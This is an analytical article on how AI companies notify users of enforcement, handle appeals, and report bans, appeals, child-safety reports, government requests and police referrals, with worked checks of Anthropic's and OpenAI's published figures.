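The objection still doesn't justify the original policy. Anthropic was already notifying users when its cybersecurity and biology safeguards triggered, and attackers have at least as much reason to probe those. Secrecy also hides the company's errors, since a researcher flagged by mistake may rely on a deliberately weakened answer and has no reason to complain. The company can tell users what action it took and under which rule without revealing which words triggered the classifier.

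The case for secrecy is stronger for spam and phishing operations, which the Santa Clara Principles already allow companies to exempt from user notice. A company that uses this exemption should report how many actions it took without notifying users.

In a post with the same title as his paper, Klyman reports that when researchers first checked in 2023, only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when enforcing their policies. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI still says only that it "may notify" users, with details and reasons.

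AI notices also need some information that platform notices don't. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of six generative AI services, found that the terms make users solely responsible for what the model produces, and users can lose their accounts over it. The notice should therefore say whether the user's request or the model's answer broke the rule, and cite the exact clause. Anthropic has defended its limits on AI development by citing both its ban on building competing models and the need to keep foreign adversaries from catching up, so an affected researcher would need to know which reason applied.

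### Appeal

The Santa Clara Principles require that an appeal give the user a chance to submit more information. This is especially important for AI because a chat log doesn't show what the user intended. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas 2024), a Center for Democracy and Technology report, gives the example of a user who asks a model to write an email requesting an overdue payment. The email could be part of a phishing scam, or an acquaintance could owe the user money. Safety researchers face the same problem because they may ask for forbidden material to test a model.

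No company could have a person review every blocked request. A reasonable arrangement is to have a person new to the case review suspensions and cut-offs. For blocked requests, the company can provide a button for reporting mistakes and have staff check a random sample of the blocks.

The report should also include the median time to decide an appeal. OpenAI's cybersecurity limits on API customers last seven days, and customers who need access sooner have to contact support. An appeal that takes eight days would be decided too late to help them. In its general policy, OpenAI promises to reverse an action if an appeal succeeds, but it says only that it "may reassess" the case and doesn't commit to using a human reviewer.

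Some users can regain access without an appeal. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute everything from an account until the user qualifies for its Trusted Access programme or the restriction expires. This helps genuine security professionals, but nobody has to decide whether the original flags were correct. A company that restores access this way should count those cases separately, because otherwise its count of reversed decisions will understate its mistakes.

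When a business builds an AI product on another company's model, users may not know which of the two refused them. Ranking Digital Rights asks the business that runs the service to deal with the model's developer on behalf of users who seek a remedy for harm. The same arrangement would make sense for appeals.

### Outside checks

Researchers can read public posts and judge whether a platform applied its rules, but chatbot conversations are private. Publishing them to prove that a suspension was fair would do more harm than the suspension. Nicholas compares three ways for outsiders to learn how people use AI.

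Users can donate their chat histories to researchers through an export tool or a browser extension. This raises few privacy concerns because the users consent, but people who donate may not resemble those who don't. The bias is severe for studying enforcement, because people running scams won't volunteer their logs. Wrongly suspended users might donate theirs if they still have access, so companies should let suspended users download their history. Researchers could then use the donations to expose bad decisions, but not to measure how common misuse is.

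Transparency reports carry little privacy risk, but the company controls the method and can use the report to serve its own interests. Nicholas wants them to cover ordinary use in areas such as health care and education, which would give readers the missing totals to compare enforcement figures against. In 2024, for example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Outsiders didn't know how many people had been asking such questions or what they had asked, so they couldn't judge whether the block mostly prevented misinformation or mostly kept voters from getting useful answers.

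**Direct access.** A company can let researchers examine its chat logs or can run queries for them. Of the three options, only this one could let outsiders recheck a representative set of the company's decisions. It also poses the greatest risk to privacy. Techniques such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to hide individuals, may reduce that risk, but Nicholas doubts they will always reduce it enough. Companies also worry about their reputations and trade secrets.

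Limited direct access would suit an enforcement report. Independent reviewers, bound by confidentiality, could recheck a random sample of suspensions using logs with personal details removed, and publish how often they disagreed with the company. The sample could be small, and the review would test the company's judgment as well as the accuracy of its figures.

None of this works if the developer can't see how people use its model. Developers that release open weights, the files that allow anyone to run a model on their own machines, usually can't, and 12 of the 30 developers in Klyman's study released them. Their licences may forbid fraud or malware, but few people are paid to enforce them. These developers can report fully only on the services they host themselves. Other companies that host the models could report on their own customers, though Nicholas warns that monitoring at that level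 raises greater privacy concerns. The first page of a report should state which services it covers, because a developer that reports no misuse of its open model may have had no way to see any.

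## How to check the reports that AI companies publish

Anthropic publishes three enforcement figures every six months: the accounts it banned, the appeals it received, and the bans it reversed on appeal. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The number fell to 690,000 in the August 2025 update, rose to 1.45 million in the January 2026 update, and jumped to 11.4 million in the July 2026 update. The last two columns below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

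| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

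### Neither percentage is the error rate

Neither the 10.6 percent nor the 0.4 percent is the share of Anthropic's bans that were wrong, though a critic might quote the first figure that way and a defender the second.

The overturn rate of 10.6 percent covers only bans that were appealed, and there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. The error rate among the other bans may well be lower, because someone who needs Claude for work and did nothing wrong has a strong reason to appeal, while a scammer with a thousand accounts can just open more. If 10.6 percent of all bans had been mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts.

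The 0.4 percent figure assumes the opposite, that every unappealed ban was correct and that Anthropic never wrongly rejected an appeal. Some of the 42,000 reversals may not have corrected mistakes, since a reviewer can give a user who broke the rules a second chance. The bans and reversals may also fall in different reporting periods, because a user banned in June can appeal in July.

The overturn rate tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, although users appealed about as often as before. Anthropic may have become more careless, started to judge appeals more generously, or undone one large batch of bad bans, and the three totals fit all of these explanations.

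### What a sample of 1,000 bans would show

To estimate the error rate, Anthropic could recheck 1,000 bans drawn at random from all 11.4 million, whether or not the user appealed. If it found 30 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about one percentage point (1.96 times the square root of 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000). Across 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 220,000 to 460,000 mistakes, at least five times the number of reversals.

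The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of bans, so a large company doesn't need a larger sample than a small one. A sample of 1,000 would easily distinguish an error rate of 3 percent from one of 10 percent. It is less useful if mistakes are very rare, because four mistakes in 1,000 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 percent.

Sampling each kind of ban separately would also help. If nine tenths of the bans were of automatically created accounts, a single sample of 1,000 bans would include only about 100 others, and the overall error rate could be low even if the rate among ordinary users were high.

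### Changes in what the company counts

In its first two updates, Anthropic said it banned people for violating its usage policy. Since January 2026 it has also cited violations of its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use its products. The later totals could therefore include people banned only for using Claude in an unsupported region. Anthropic may have started counting new kinds of bans or may only have described the old ones more fully, so the figures before and after the change may not be comparable.

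The new wording doesn't explain the jump to 11.4 million, though, because the January and July 2026 updates list the same grounds. More users, a wave of fake accounts or stricter enforcement of the regional limits could each have caused it. A breakdown by rule would help to identify the cause, but Anthropic doesn't publish one. It also doesn't publish how many accounts are active, or how many warnings and suspensions it issues, though it lists both among its possible actions.

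The child-safety figures have a similar problem. Anthropic used to count the pieces of content it reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such material, and the total for late 2025 was 5,005. For early 2026 it counts reports instead, and gives a total of 15,079. It divides these into 12,614 matches with known images, 2,018 found by a classifier and 193 others. Those figures add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. It is worth checking such totals, since the addition takes a minute and needs no access to the company's records.

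### The revenue from customers who break the rules

Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, includes another measure of misuse. Customers the company had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). Anthropic warned that tighter restrictions on these customers could slow its growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026).

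The estimate doesn't mean that 5 to 7 percent of customers broke the rules or that 5 to 7 percent of use was harmful. One large business can bring in more money than a million free accounts, and breaking a commercial term may be a contract dispute that endangers no one. The estimate also leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't identified. But it shows a conflict of interest that the count of bans doesn't, because Anthropic loses money when it enforces its rules. A good report would therefore state how long the company keeps serving a paying customer after it finds a violation.

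### What OpenAI puts first

The headline numbers in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for January to June 2026 are government requests and child-safety reports. They include no worldwide count of bans, appeals or reversals, so readers can't calculate even the two imperfect percentages that they can for Anthropic.

The government figures are more detailed. Non-content requests are for information such as a user's name, email address and payment details, while content requests are for what the user typed or what the model answered. OpenAI received 57 non-content and 13 content requests in the second half of 2024, and 620 non-content and 146 content requests in the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI also reported that it disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests and only one of ten emergency requests. As with the early platform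 reports, the public can learn more from these figures about what governments do than about what the company does.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. OpenAI may report the same user or image several times, and its total includes follow-up reports, so the total doesn't show how many offenders there were. The gap also doesn't show that ChatGPT has the worse problem, because neither company gives the number of users or uploaded images alongside its total.

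Readers also have to separate figures for the chatbot from figures for the whole company when they look at Google, Meta and Microsoft. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) studied policy documents from six AI companies and note that these three companies' law enforcement documents apply company-wide. A total for Google could include Gmail as well as the Gemini chatbot, so it can't be used to judge Gemini alone. Cheon and colleagues found no law enforcement policy for xAI, which makes Grok.

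### The reports for the EU

Anthropic and OpenAI also report under the Digital Services Act, using the EU's common templates, but neither report covers the whole company. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom GPTs, the video generator Sora 1 and a developer forum. It covers only users in the EU and doesn't list the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Anthropic adds that the templates don't always suit a service like Claude. The two reports cover periods of different lengths, and neither provides the missing worldwide totals.

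OpenAI's cover letter explains several counting rules that a reader would be unlikely to guess from the spreadsheet:

- **Warnings:** OpenAI files them under suspensions of service. If it warned 900 users and suspended 100, the template would show 1,000 suspensions. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists warnings and account restrictions as separate kinds of action.
- **Several actions on one item:** If OpenAI removes a piece of content and closes the account behind it, it reports two actions. The number of actions can therefore exceed the number of violations.
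- **Complaints from users:** These stay under the category the complainant chose, even when OpenAI finds a different violation.
- **Response times:** For a broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median of one hour, and another has two notices with a median of 99 hours. The category's median would come out at 50 hours, although OpenAI handled almost every notice far sooner.

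OpenAI also states that it received no orders from EU member states' authorities to remove content or provide information in 2025. This DSA figure covers only binding orders of a particular legal kind from EU countries, so it can be true even though the worldwide figures show 309 government requests for user data in the second half of that year alone.

### Threat reports

Threat reports, in which a company describes selected cases of misuse, give details that the totals lack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how scammers used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages that were less obviously written by a non-native speaker. It also follows up on a fraud network that OpenAI had exposed in 2025. Sophia (2026), in a Reuters story on the report, lists an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that was used to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister,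 and a fake dating service that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Other users posed as law firms to target people who had already lost money to fraud.

These details are useful to other companies, the police and potential victims, who could not learn how the fraud works from a table row such as "fraud: 2,000 suspensions".

But readers can't tell from the cases how common misuse is. The company has to detect an operation, investigate it and decide to publish it, and each step favours some cases over others. Three published scams could be all the company found or three out of thousands. If the next report contains six, scammers may have become more active, or the company may have hired more investigators. Readers also can't use the mix of cases to rank threats, because a foreign state's influence campaign is more newsworthy than another romance scam. Companies could fix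 part of this by stating how many operations they investigated in the period and how they chose which ones to publish.

### Police referrals and Tumbler Ridge

Companies publish the least data on their own referrals of users to the police. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's role in a letter to the Canadian government. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police. After the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that the shooter had a second account.

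This case would have appeared in an ordinary enforcement table as one correct ban. The decision that mattered was not to refer it. To make such decisions visible, a company would have to report how many cases its staff considered for referral as well as how many they referred. As the second account shows, it would also be useful to report how many banned users the company later catches with new accounts.

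O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised Canada direct contacts for its police and better detection of repeat offenders.

Some Canadian politicians wanted national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against using the law to lower the threshold for contacting them. He warns that the same duty could spread to email and other private writing, and that users could be investigated over harmless remarks. He would instead require companies to publish the standards they use and annual totals of their disclosures to governments and police. He also thinks the public should judge OpenAI by whether it followed its own process, which outsiders can do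 only if they know what that process is.

Cheon and colleagues show how little companies disclose about referrals. They read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI against criteria drawn partly from the rules on when therapists and communications providers may break confidentiality. The criteria include whether the harm is serious and imminent, whether the target is identifiable, and whether a human makes the decision. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to other people and stated that trained staff review the cases. No other company did both. No company specified which facts lead to a referral, and none promised to tell the user afterwards, even once the danger had passed.

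OpenAI's good result depends on its safety notice taking priority over its privacy policy, which still allows it to share data with governments for broader reasons, such as protecting property. OpenAI doesn't say which document prevails, and Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice. If the privacy policy comes first, none of the six companies has narrowed its referrals. The three evaluators, who all helped write the study, all agreed on 41 of their 48 judgments, but they judged only what the companies publish, not how the companies handle real cases.

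Reporting users to the police also carries a risk, opposite to the one in Tumbler Ridge. Police in Florida arrested a woman in September 2026 after Anthropic contacted the authorities about her messages to Claude, in which she said she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic's July 2026 update gives no figure for referrals of this kind, so readers don't know how many there are.

### "Over 200" referrals

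OpenAI reported on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not break this figure down by country, agency or type of threat. It also did not give the number of arrests, a figure for an earlier quarter, or the total number of users or conversations.

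Even without more detail, this number is useful when compared with OpenAI's other figures. Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' chats in the first six months of 2026. OpenAI made more referrals than that in three months. The comparison is rough, since the periods differ and one request can cover several accounts, but referrals are no longer rare compared with the government requests that OpenAI has reported for years.

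The number of referrals depends partly on OpenAI's criteria and staffing, so it would be wrong to treat it as a measure of violent intent among users. OpenAI changed its criteria before the third quarter, so the same conversations could now produce more referrals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages they have to read. If OpenAI hired more reviewers, referrals could rise without any change in what users write.

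OpenAI says the referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news stories as evidence. According to Rijo, one is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Two cases picked by OpenAI can't show how the other 200 or so turned out. To show that, OpenAI would need to ask the police what they did with each referral and publish how many they considered credible, how many they dismissed and how many they never answered.

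OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't committed to any particular figures. The report should include the new penalties OpenAI has announced. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. These measures were due to start in the weeks after the October announcement, so the first report can cover at most two months of them. A rise in penalties in the second report would partly reflect the longer period.

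The main US state laws on advanced AI are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Neither requires them to regularly publish totals of bans, appeals or police referrals, so companies decide what to publish about these.
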